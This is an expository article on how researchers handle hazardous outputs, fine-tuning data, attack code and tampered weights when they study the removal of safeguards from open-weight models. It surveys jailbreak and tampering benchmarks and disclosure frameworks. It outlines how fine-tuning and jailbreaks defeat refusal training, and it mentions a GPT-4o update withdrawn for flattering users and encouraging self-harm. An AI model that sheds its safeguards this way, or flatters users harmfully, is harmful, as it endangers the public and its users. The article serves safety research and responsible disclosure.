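# Redacting and handling hazardous model outputs in research on open-weight safeguards

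## Why outputs of tampered models are hard to publish

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numerical values it acquired in training. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are examples. Developers usually build in safeguards meant to stop these models from giving harmful help. One common safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Another is removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers who test these safeguards often end up with the text the safeguards were meant to prevent, and must then decide how much of it to print, who may see the rest, and where to keep it.

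The tests involve tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal states so that a safeguard stops working. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for secret interference with a system during its development. The usual method of tampering is fine-tuning, a further round of training on a fairly small set of examples. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can also add filters that block bad requests and answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can switch such filters off. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose.

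Testing a model as its developer released it therefore gives only weak evidence about what a determined user could get from it. Yet evaluators often test only that version, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for resistance to tampering. A more demanding test is to tamper with the model before questioning it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) provide software for this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, with 283 questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Running all the questions once on one tampered model can produce up to 1,111 answers, and the toolkit comes with support for ten models. The researchers may have wanted only to count refusals, but their saved answers include hazardous generations, which are model-written text that could help someone cause serious harm.

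### Complied, correct, useful

An example output in a paper can support three different claims: that the model complied with the request, that its answer was correct, and that the answer would help someone.

Suppose, as an invented and harmless example, that a developer trains a model to refuse all questions about mending bicycle punctures, and a tester removes the refusals by fine-tuning. When asked again, the model gives twelve numbered steps. To show that the model complied, the tester needs to print little more than "First, take the wheel off the frame." To show that the answer is correct, the tester needs all twelve steps, because a wrong drying time for the glue at step eight spoils the repair, and someone who knows bicycles has to read them. Showing that the answer is useful is harder still. Even the full text is not enough, because the tester has to find out whether people who have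 it mend more punctures than people who have a repair manual.

Showing that a tampered model complies with a harmful request is easier and less hazardous than showing that its answer is correct. If the request were about a weapon, the opening line of the answer would be enough to show compliance and would give a reader almost nothing useful. Showing correctness would take the complete answer, checked by experts, which would be the most dangerous document in the project.

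Counting responses that contain no refusal is a weak way to measure whether a model gave harmful answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on 50 harmful requests each, using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a safeguard without changing the weights. One method succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant that the response contained no stock phrase of refusal, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a second model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Nobody had validated the second model as a judge, so the lower figure is unreliable. But Nguyen and colleagues also read 50 of the responses themselves and found that 31, though counted as successes by the first measure, merely restated the request without answering it.

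A short excerpt can hide the same emptiness. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published result whose authors had illustrated it with a truncated output, apparently the start of instructions for a bomb. The full responses turned out to be mostly vacuous or incoherent. Souly and colleagues therefore score both willingness and capability:

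score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a willing answer with no content. The formula does not measure correctness, so a fluent but wrong answer can score high if it is specific and convincing.

How often a compliant answer is correct seems to depend on the model. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then bypassed the refusals with eight different attacks. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. A later study of five Claude models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), found that the loss shrinks as models become more capable and nearly vanishes for the strongest. That study covers only one family of closed models and uses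 harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, but it is evidence against assuming that whatever a broken safeguard lets through is probably useless.

Dombrowski and colleagues assess correctness without needing any dangerous prose. They measure how often the model complies with their dangerous questions and, separately, how accurate it is on a proxy task, a safer task on which performance is thought to track performance on the hazardous one. Their proxy is a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but benign material. The software records which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. Multiplying the compliance rate by the proxy accuracy gives an estimate of what they call effective dangerous capability. In an invented example, a model complies 5% of the time before tampering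 and 90% after it, and scores 60% on the proxy both times. Its estimated effective dangerous capability rises from 0.03 to 0.54, and the difference, 0.51, is the "safety gap".

The two rates come from different questions, so their product could mislead if a model complies mostly when it doesn't know the answer. Dombrowski and colleagues call the product a limited estimator. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. The researchers know of no such benchmark, and they note that publishing one could be a serious security risk.

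The claim a study needs to support depends on the safeguard it tests. A study of refusal training needs to measure whether the model complies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests the removal of hazardous material from training data, and this safeguard has worked if the model answers willingly but incorrectly. An excerpt that shows only the start of a cooperative answer would therefore not be evidence against the safeguard.

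Measuring how useful a text is requires experiments on people. These experiments measure marginal uplift, the help a text gives beyond what its reader could already obtain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, found that access to language models did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, though so few participants finished in either group that the result is not very informative. Access did help with one component, cell culture. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a large effect on work done at a computer, where novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The results may differ because laboratory work requires manual skill that computer work does not. A reader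 could not have predicted either result from a sample of the model's output, however long.

### Text that distresses and text that enables

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for this danger. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, where the information may do harm or enable someone to do harm. The definition deliberately excludes false information, so a wrong recipe from a model is not an information hazard, even if it injures the person who tries it. An author who has not checked whether a model's answer is correct therefore does not know whether it is an information hazard.

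Several of Bostrom's categories fit text that enables harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent option among many, which saves an adversary the search even if that option is already in print. Other categories describe harm to the reader. Information can cause sadness or other bad psychological effects, and a vivid account can trigger reactions that a dry one would not.

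Papers on model safety often treat these two kinds of harm the same way, with a content warning at the top. A warning makes sense for text that offends or distresses, because a reader who would rather not see racist abuse can stop. It does nothing about enabling text, because the reader to worry about wants that text, and a warning helps him find it. Tone is not a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart. A list of quantities and temperatures may upset nobody and be the most hazardous page in the study, while a hateful advertisement for a shop teaches no one how to do harm. Some text is both distressing and enabling, and needs both a warning and removal.

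One solution is to choose requests whose answers are already easy to find. Souly and colleagues selected prompts that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, and concluded that publishing the responses would create no information hazard. By Bostrom's account, that conclusion is slightly too strong, because repeating public facts can still draw attention to them. The remaining risk is probably small for the kind of request they chose, but it would be harder to dismiss for a topic where the difficulty is knowing which of many public methods works.

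### Why waiting for a fix does not work

In computer security, researchers who find a dangerous flaw customarily tell the developer privately, wait for the developer to release a fix, and then publish. By the time outsiders can read how the attack worked, most users are no longer exposed to it.

When evaluators find problems with a closed AI model, its developer can withdraw it. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside evaluators found that it was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned at release that attackers could fine-tune the models and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

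The custom breaks down for two reasons. First, the developer cannot deliver a repair to people who already have the weights. It can post a new version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no guarantee users will adopt it, and attackers have good reason to keep the old one. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but copies survive on private machines and reappear elsewhere. Second, there may be no repair to deliver. A software flaw is usually a specific, localized mistake, whereas tampering exploits the ability to change the weights, which is what makes an open-weight model open. Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

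A researcher who agrees to withhold a finding about an open-weight model "until it is fixed" may never be able to publish it. Telling the developer is still worthwhile, since it can change how the next model is trained or whether its weights are released at all. Withholding a finding until it is fixed works best before release, when a repair can still reach everyone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) describes such a period for Z.AI's model GLM-5.3, when vetted security partners tested the model under controlled conditions and the full weights were released only after safety evaluations were complete. After the weights are released, researchers have to decide what to publish based on what the publication itself would add.

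### What a study can release

A study of tampering produces at least five things that its authors can publish or withhold. Each is useful in different ways to readers who want to check the work and readers who want to misuse it.

The prompts are the questions researchers put to the model. They show what the researchers tested and thought worth asking, which is at most an idea or attention hazard. The outputs are the model's answers, which carry the hazards already described. The fine-tuning data are the examples used to break the safeguard. They can be hazardous too, because a set made for this purpose may pair harmful requests with full answers. The attack code automates the tampering. The tampered weights are a working model with its safeguard removed.

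Researchers can publish some of their materials and withhold others. Dombrowski and colleagues release their 1,111 questions but withhold the answers, explicitly to avoid information hazards. Their toolkit also includes code for removing safeguards and a fine-tuning set of 51 harmful requests with compliant responses. OpenAI made adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss for its own tests and did not release the weights.

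Withholding the outputs achieves little if the tampered weights are public, because anyone who has the model can generate similar outputs or ask it more dangerous questions that the researchers chose not to ask. Downloaders don't need to know how to tamper with a model themselves. Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from developers and professional teams who can, and they observe that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for everyone else to run. Publishing attack code and fine-tuning data has nearly the same effect when the original model is free to download, though using them takes computing power and some skill, and a good deal of both for the largest models.

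Outputs still matter even though thousands of stripped models are already in circulation. An answer in a paper has usually had more work put into it than one a novice gets at home. The researchers may have spent weeks finding the best way to ask, picked the strongest of many responses, and had a specialist confirm that it is right. Zhang found that language models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that ordinary users fail to use much of a model's ability. A selected and verified answer could therefore be more useful to a novice than the model that wrote it.

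## What papers on open-weight attacks print and withhold

Four studies of tampering from 2025 and 2026 all report what their models wrote mainly as scores, but they differ on whether to publish most other materials. OpenAI keeps its altered weights private and describes its method in outline, while two other teams publish software that repeats their attacks on any suitable model.

In the OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss before its release, making it as dangerous as they could to estimate what a skilled attacker might achieve. The table compares their choices with those of *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and Dombrowski and colleagues.

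| | Wallace and colleagues | *Deep Ignorance* | *TamperBench* | Dombrowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Describe the tests, some of them built privately | Public multiple-choice benchmark; key prompts in an appendix | Existing public sets of harmful requests | Release 1,111 questions and print samples |
| Outputs | Scores | Scores | Scores, and counts from a manual reading | Scores; leave answers out of the released dataset |
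| Training data | Name the sources, several of them internal | Links to the data for both training stages | Existing public sets | Release 51 harmful training pairs and print three |
| Code | Method in outline | Code for filtering and evaluation | Attack code and settings | Attack code and settings |
| Weights | Withhold the tampered weights | Filtered and unfiltered models | Users make their own tampered models | Users make their own tampered models |
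| Reason given | High-level details are safe enough to share | Lets others study the effect of removing data | The field needs comparable tests | "To avoid information hazards" (for the answers) |

These four studies are too few to represent the field, and they are not independent. Staff of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, wrote the Safety Gap Toolkit and worked on *TamperBench*, and Stephen Casper is an author of both *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers with fewer ties to AI safety may well make different choices.

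### OpenAI's private weights

Wallace and colleagues altered gpt-oss in two ways. In the first, they trained it to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero. In the second, they also trained it on biology or hacking tasks, with access to a web browser or a computer terminal. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

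They discuss their decision about release in three sentences under the heading "Responsible disclosure". They acknowledge that the paper could teach attackers something, but judge that the benefits of openness outweigh this risk because they share only high-level details. This reasoning covers the description of the method. They also say that they do not release the tuned weights, but give no separate reason for withholding them.

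OpenAI's findings suggest a reason for withholding the weights. Publishing the model that merely stopped refusing would probably have added little, since, as the researchers point out, "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. The biology model was much harder to make, because it required OpenAI's own training system and several internal datasets. According to a footnote, assembling some of that data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Releasing the biology model's weights would have let others skip the hardest part of the work.

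Even so, the weights might have given a malicious user only a modest gain. On most of the biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss model matched other open models or scored slightly higher, and the comparison is biased in its favor because the researchers had not tuned the other models in the same way. It also scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on almost every test. But a small gain is reason enough to withhold the weights, because nobody can recall them once they are public and a reader can follow the argument without them.

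As a result, outsiders cannot rerun the tests. Even a team that rebuilt the whole procedure would get slightly different numbers, because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, not the downloadable one. One outside group, the biotechnology-risk non-profit SecureBio, ran four further biology evaluations with OpenAI. On average, the tuned models performed about as well as o3. This is better evidence than a company's word alone, though readers have to trust both organisations.

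### Publishing both the safe model and the unsafe one

*Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. It released both the filtered models and the baseline, an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. The safeguard is the filtered models' lack of this knowledge, so the baseline has no safeguard to remove by tampering.

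Releasing the unfiltered baseline was nonetheless low-risk. The researchers stopped improving it once it answered about 50% of the biology questions correctly in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public four-way multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. Dombrowski and colleagues used the same benchmark as their proxy task, and a Llama model with only one billion parameters scored 57%, while one with eight billion scored 73%. The two teams may have scored the test somewhat differently, but the unfiltered baseline appears to be less capable in this subject than models that were already free to download.

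*Deep Ignorance* links to its filtering code and to the data for both stages of training, which were 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text and then 50 billion tokens with more specialised material. The stronger of the two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. Someone with the full data and the filter could in principle collect the removed documents. In Bostrom's terms this would be a weak attention hazard, because a crude keyword filter also picks up a great deal of ordinary biology. Withholding the removed documents would also protect little, because most of them come from the open web.

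A smaller collection used in the same project is less freely available. The researchers built the blocklist by extracting terms from 24,453 documents collected for WMDP as examples of hazardous biology. WMDP's test questions are public, but the documents are available only to people who register. The difference makes sense if the hazard lies in the selection, because relevant documents are hard to find in a twelfth of the web, and someone has already picked them out for the smaller set.

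*Deep Ignorance* describes its data filtering openly, but readers cannot easily compare its results with those of a study that only outlines its method. Wallace and colleagues also examined data filtering and found less hopeful results. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving the amount of several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The two results could conflict, or OpenAI could have removed too little data. Casper and colleagues discuss both studies and find a precise comparison difficult because developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it. That information would not help anyone build a weapon. A company may omit it for commercial reasons, but readers cannot tell whether the reason was commercial or security-related.

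### Toolkits that release the attack

The case for publishing attack code rests on the field's poor record of testing its own defences. According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but other teams break the best defences within several hundred. If each team tests its defence with its own attack, nobody can compare the results. A shared set of attacks also makes it harder for a team to choose a weak one.

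In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed an early defence called TAR, a training method meant to make a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, and released the weights of a model they had defended with it. When *TamperBench* attacked that model, its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of the same Llama model without the defence. But before any attack, the defended model scored only 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against about 45% for the undefended one. Part of the drop came from formatting, since 22% of the defended model's responses lacked the letter that the test required. When a second model graded the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%, so most of the drop was real.

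Outsiders could measure that effect on the actual model because Tamirisa and colleagues had published its weights. Defended weights are among the safest things a study can release, since they normally give an attacker nothing that the undefended original doesn't. *TamperBench* also used published weights for the four other ready-made defended models in its main comparison.

Attack code is a harder case. *TamperBench* and the Safety Gap Toolkit both automate the removal of safeguards, and their papers print the training settings in appendices, in far more detail than OpenAI gave. Their defence is that the methods were already public. *TamperBench* reimplements attacks from earlier papers and takes its harmful training examples from existing datasets, and the Safety Gap Toolkit also collects known techniques. The convenience is new, and it gives some help to users who can run a program but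 could not have written it. However, a person who wants a model without refusals can already download one, which is easier than running either toolkit.

Dombrowski and colleagues created new harmful material for their study, with 51 pairs of requests and responses for fine-tuning and another 20 for evaluation. An appendix prints three pairs in full. All three responses agree to help and then ask the user for more details, and only the one about manipulating share prices also sketches a plan, in very general terms. The printed pairs show what kind of data removes a refusal, and they give no practical help with a weapon. Because they are training examples, they don't show how the tampered models answered.

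The paper also prints sample questions from the set of 1,111. Several name a particular organism or chemical, and a list of names can be an attention hazard even without answers. The risk is lower here because a language model generated the topics and questions, and a second model discarded those it classified as safe. No specialist chose the names as especially promising, so an adversary learns little from seeing them on the list. The same questions written by a weapons expert would deserve more caution.

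### How much text lies behind the scores

A paper may include no examples of hazardous text because the researchers withheld them or because they never produced any. Multiple-choice tests produce none. The answer letters that Dombrowski and colleagues recorded in their proxy task need no redaction. Because the questions are public, publishing the letters would let others check the score question by question.

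The appendix gives compliance rates on the biological, chemical and cyber questions for 53 versions of the Llama and Qwen models, 42 of them tampered with. At one answer per question, that is almost 59,000 responses. Many of the tampered models complied more than 70% of the time, so the team must have generated tens of thousands of cooperative answers about weapons and cyberattacks. It is unknown how many were correct. The explanation about information hazards concerns the answers left out of the released dataset, but the paper does not mention what happened to the responses from the team's own experiments.

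*TamperBench* must have produced a lot of text as well. Its main comparison covers 21 models, and the researchers ran 40 trials on each model for eight of the nine attacks. Each of these 6,720 trials ended with the altered model answering a set of harmful requests. The requests were the low-hazard ones that Souly and colleagues chose, so most of this text is unpleasant rather than useful for causing harm. A smaller comparison with other safety tests also used questions from the Safety Gap Toolkit, and those answers could be more dangerous.

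*TamperBench* describes model responses without printing them. The researchers read ten responses from each of eight models before and after tampering, 160 in all, and sorted them into categories such as direct reply, refusal and incoherent text. The instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters gave five direct replies out of ten before tampering and ten out of ten afterwards. Mistral's base model gave four incoherent responses out of ten before tampering, which a count of refusals alone would have missed. Ten responses per model is a small sample, and the researchers warn that a direct reply need not be harmful. Still, these counts give readers more information about the models' behaviour than one striking excerpt would, and publishing them carries no hazard.

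When the papers quote model outputs, they quote harmless failures. One defended model repeated the word "assistant" over and over, and about a fifth of its answers contained phrases left over from the instructions used to prepare its training data. These outputs explain why the model scored so badly on general knowledge, and there is no reason to withhold them.

The tests in the gpt-oss study range from harmless to very sensitive. One is multiple-choice, and two others require short answers about mistakes in laboratory procedures. The most sensitive, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, requires long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat. On that test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The tuned version scored higher than human experts, whose score the researchers put at roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues must therefore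 have produced long, partly correct answers on the subject that gpt-oss was trained to avoid.

An automated grader marked those answers against detailed rubrics that set out what a good answer contains. The rubrics may be more dangerous than anything the model wrote, because they list only correct information, while the model's answers include errors that a novice cannot easily identify. Any study that checks hazardous answers for correctness will have a rubric or something similar to protect, even if it deletes every output.

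*Deep Ignorance* relies mainly on multiple-choice scores, so most of its evidence needed no redaction. The experiments probably also produced some free text, since one appendix includes instructions for an automated grader of responses to jailbreaks.

### How specific the reasons are

The two explicit decisions to withhold something come with very little explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues give their reason as "To avoid information hazards", and later add that such hazards limit which datasets they can release. Wallace and colleagues do not explain why they withheld the weights. Neither group says how anyone judged the hazard, or whether a qualified researcher could ask to see the material.

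The reasons are also easy to miss. Dombrowski and colleagues give theirs in the description of the dataset, although a reader would expect to find them in the impact statement at the end of the paper. In that statement, which is two sentences long, they hope the work will encourage better evaluations and sturdier safeguards, and they do not mention misuse. OpenAI explains its reasons in the section on the threat model. A reader who judged these papers by their closing statements would think the researchers had given the matter less thought than they had.

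A short reason for withholding something can be enough when the hazard is obvious, as with a correct answer about a biological weapon. It is more of a problem for borderline items, such as the tampered weights of a mid-sized model or a marking scheme for basic laboratory technique, where reasonable researchers could disagree and a reader would want to know the deciding reason. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight safety depends on openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. An author who accepts this would disclose by default and explain each exception.

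### A survey from cybersecurity

The best count of such decisions comes from a neighbouring field, research on AI agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present such an agent as their main contribution and report tests in which it carried out attacks. They found 35 of the papers through Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the other 19 among works that cite two early papers in the field, one of which was their own.

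Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points based on the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research, and on the 2026 rules of six security conferences. They scored most points as explicit, partial or absent, but used separate categories for the release of materials. One researcher coded all the papers and discussed difficult cases with the other. Two language models then coded the papers independently, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

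Twenty papers (37%) had a titled ethics section, another 17 (31%) discussed ethics elsewhere in the text, and the remaining 17 did not discuss it. Twenty-one papers (39%) published their source code, and six (11%) printed the attack prompts without the full code. Four (7%) stated that they withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons. The other 23 (43%) did not mention whether the code was available.

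Twenty-seven papers released neither code nor prompts, and only four of them gave security as the reason. In the other 23, the reason may have been caution, commercial plans, or a failure to consider release at all. Happe and Cito found that 31 papers (57%) recognised that the work could be misused, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete measure against it. The share taking some measure rose to 70% when they made generous assumptions, such as counting silence about the code as a deliberate precaution. A sentence explaining the missing code in each paper that didn't mention it would have removed most of this uncertainty.

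Papers that released code or prompts discussed possible misuse more often (19 of 27) than papers that released neither (12 of 27). Authors who publish an attack tool may feel more need to justify themselves, or authors who are careful about ethics may also be careful about reproducibility. Both explanations are consistent with the survey results.

Conference rules may change these habits. Two leading venues, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, now require an ethics section. USENIX also expects authors to describe their precautions or list the risks they have not addressed. Most of the 54 papers predate these rules. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without preventing any.

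The survey is only indirect evidence about tampering research. It covers cyberattacks and deliberately excludes benchmarks and capability evaluations, and all four tampering studies would probably fall into those categories. A penetration-testing agent is also a finished tool, so its developers mainly have to decide whether to release code. Happe and Cito recorded whether papers released code and prompts, but had no category for example outputs or transcripts (full records of a model's inputs and outputs). Their figures show that papers in a related field often don't mention release, but not how often researchers withhold model outputs.

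## Choosing what to generate and sorting outputs by hazard

A research team determines much of what it will later have to withhold when it designs its test. Answers that are a letter from A to D need no redaction, but if the model writes a page of instructions, someone has to read, classify and guard it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that a model ought to refuse. Each model received each prompt ten times, which produced about 207,000 responses. Scoring them required knowing only whether each response contained the substance that the prompt asked for.

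A team can generate less hazardous text by using a proxy task on a safer subject, by asking for a shorter answer, or both.

| Form of test | What a good score shows | Text left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The model can pick the right fact from a list | Letters |
| Short answer | It can supply the fact without a list | A phrase or sentence, sensitive mainly in quantity |
| Free text, cut off after a few words | It complies | Opening lines |
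| Full free text | It complies and, if experts check the answer, is correct | Complete instructions wherever the model succeeds |
| Proxy task in any of these forms | The same ability on a safer subject | Mostly harmless text |

Cutting answers off during generation suits a study that measures only compliance, but a compliant opening can be followed by nonsense, as in the bomb example that Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce.

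Asking fewer hazardous questions also leaves less hazardous text to guard, but it makes the measured compliance rate less precise. If a tampered model complies with 80% of 40 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. With 120 prompts, it falls to about 7. Sampling the same prompt more often narrows the margin much less, because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, and each repeat adds another text to guard. A team that wants precision is usually better off with more prompts and fewer samples of each.

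### What a proxy can miss

The WMDP benchmark, which *Deep Ignorance* and Dombrowski and colleagues both used, shows how researchers build a proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides knowledge into green (general science), yellow (expert knowledge close to a hazard) and red (the hazard itself). All 4,157 questions come from the yellow band, and each tests a precursor, neighbour or component of something in the red band. If the hazardous skill were making a wedding cake, baking a plain sponge would be a precursor, making a birthday cake a neighbour, and making the icing a component.

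Li and colleagues argue that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the surrounding knowledge probably can't help with a weapon, while a model that has it may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that the 408 chemistry questions do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation.

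The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored poorly on the biology questions but could still use the relevant information when a prompt supplied it, for example through a search tool. Testing a model without documents therefore underestimates what a user could get from it by supplying them.

Li and colleagues checked their proxy against 122 biology questions they had set aside while writing the benchmark because the questions were too sensitive to publish. They tested two open-weight models on these questions before and after applying a method meant to erase hazardous knowledge. Both times, each model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. This is good evidence that the erasure reached beyond the published subject matter, but it comes from only two models. The private questions were also multiple choice, so the check does not show that either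 set predicts the quality of a full written answer.

A proxy can also make a model look less capable than it is. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write scripts for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA, a routine technique. A program checked the scripts in simulation, so nobody had to judge any prose. When the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini-high run a real robot, all three attempts produced the intended DNA, a higher success rate than in the simulation. They suspect the model had not always tested its work in the simulator. In the laboratory, a person passed error messages back until the script ran. The gap may therefore reflect the amount of feedback rather than the difference between simulated and real equipment, but a team relying on the simulated score alone would have underestimated the model.

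A team can reasonably run the proxy on every version of the model and collect full answers on the hazardous subject for only a small set of prompts, enough to check whether the proxy score and performance on the hazardous subject change together after tampering. If they don't, the team cannot use the proxy score as a substitute for testing the hazardous subject directly.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

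After choosing the test, the team needs a provisional plan for what it will report. The most detailed template is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models. It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers, with an asterisk on the eight whose tier may change with the results.

| Tier | Items |
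|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level evaluation methods; methods for public benchmarks; participant profile; models tested\*; task examples\*; analysis methodology\*; key high-level findings\*; results on public benchmarks; study limitations |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth evaluation methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; high-level model enhancements\* |
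| Private | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

Trusted networks include government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers. Private disclosure goes to those responsible for protecting the model, usually its developer. A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. Enhancements, such as fine-tuning, make a model more capable. Under the scheme, information is restricted by default and goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard.

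The asterisks mean that a team cannot finish its publication plan before the experiment. The name of a tested model is normally public, but the Frontier Model Forum advises against publishing it if the results expose a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. *BioTIER* appears to apply the same principle to the name of a topic. One theme in its most dangerous set accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Marshall and colleagues give the theme only a code, "for safety". The topic's name might have been harmless in a list of risky topics, but adversaries would learn what to ask if it appeared next to that result.

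A team can still write down in advance which results would move an item to another tier. Otherwise it will decide after it knows which results are embarrassing or exciting. Selective withholding also affects what the published literature seems to show.

For benchmarks, the Forum advises printing one example question with the hazardous detail removed, such as the name of the virus. Readers can still see the type of question and roughly how hard it is. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard developed with 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also ask for an example response. If either is too sensitive to print, they recommend showing it to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement.

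The Forum's scheme fits open-weight models badly in several places. The Forum suggests keeping a specific vulnerability private until someone patches it or a set period has passed, such as 12 months. A patch can't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so only the time limit applies, and the same attack still works on those weights after it expires. Delay may still help if stronger models without safeguards have become available by then, because breaking the old one would add little. A team would do better to compare the old model directly with those available than to wait for a set date.

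The advice on naming models is also hard to apply, because two passages conflict when a released open-weight model has a serious weakness. One says to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help mitigate the problem. The other says not to name it if the weakness is serious. Naming the model seems better when the weakness is only that fine-tuning removes refusals, which is true of open-weight models generally. The case for withholding the name is stronger when one model has a hazardous skill that others lack.

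Tampering studies also depend on the items that the scheme restricts most. The scheme places their method, fine-tuning, in the trusted tier and keeps the fine-tuning examples private because they count as training data. *TamperBench* and the Safety Gap Toolkit would both break these rules. According to a footnote, many experts wanted enhancement methods made public, but the Forum found too little consensus. The footnote suggests reporting the hours of effort or the general principle instead, which is close to what OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

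The scheme classifies parts of a report but has no category for model outputs. A team holding thousands of outputs needs a way to classify each one.

### Criteria for a single output

Five properties determine how sensitive an output is: how severe the possible harm is, how specific the text is, whether it is correct, whether the same help is available elsewhere, and what it adds to other outputs.

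Severity depends mostly on the prompt, so a team can grade it before generating any outputs. United States policy on dual-use research offers a threshold. According to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), the policy covers biological research that someone could directly misuse, with serious and wide effects on public health and safety. A prompt about a pathogen that could cause an epidemic meets that threshold, while one about insulting a colleague does not.

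An answer that gives the temperature, duration and next step of a process is more specific than one that says only that the process requires heat. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) uses an ordered scale for biological AI systems, from refusal to harmful help with a whole workflow. An ordered scale is better for sorting outputs by hazard than a yes-or-no label because most compliant outputs fall between the extremes.

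Correctness is the hardest to establish, and even a wrong answer can be sensitive. Marshall and colleagues point out that a slightly incorrect answer differs in kind from an accurate and actionable one, but they do not yet measure the difference. A wrong answer may name the right approach and err only in a detail that a competent reader would fix. If a grader has noted that step four is wrong, the reader knows where to look. Readers can also find errors by comparing repeated samples. If four answers about baking bread give oven temperatures of 230, 230, 320 and 230 degrees, a reader can discard the odd one. A dangerously wrong answer may also injure whoever tries it, which is a reason to withhold it even if it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. An unchecked answer should therefore have the same class as a correct one.

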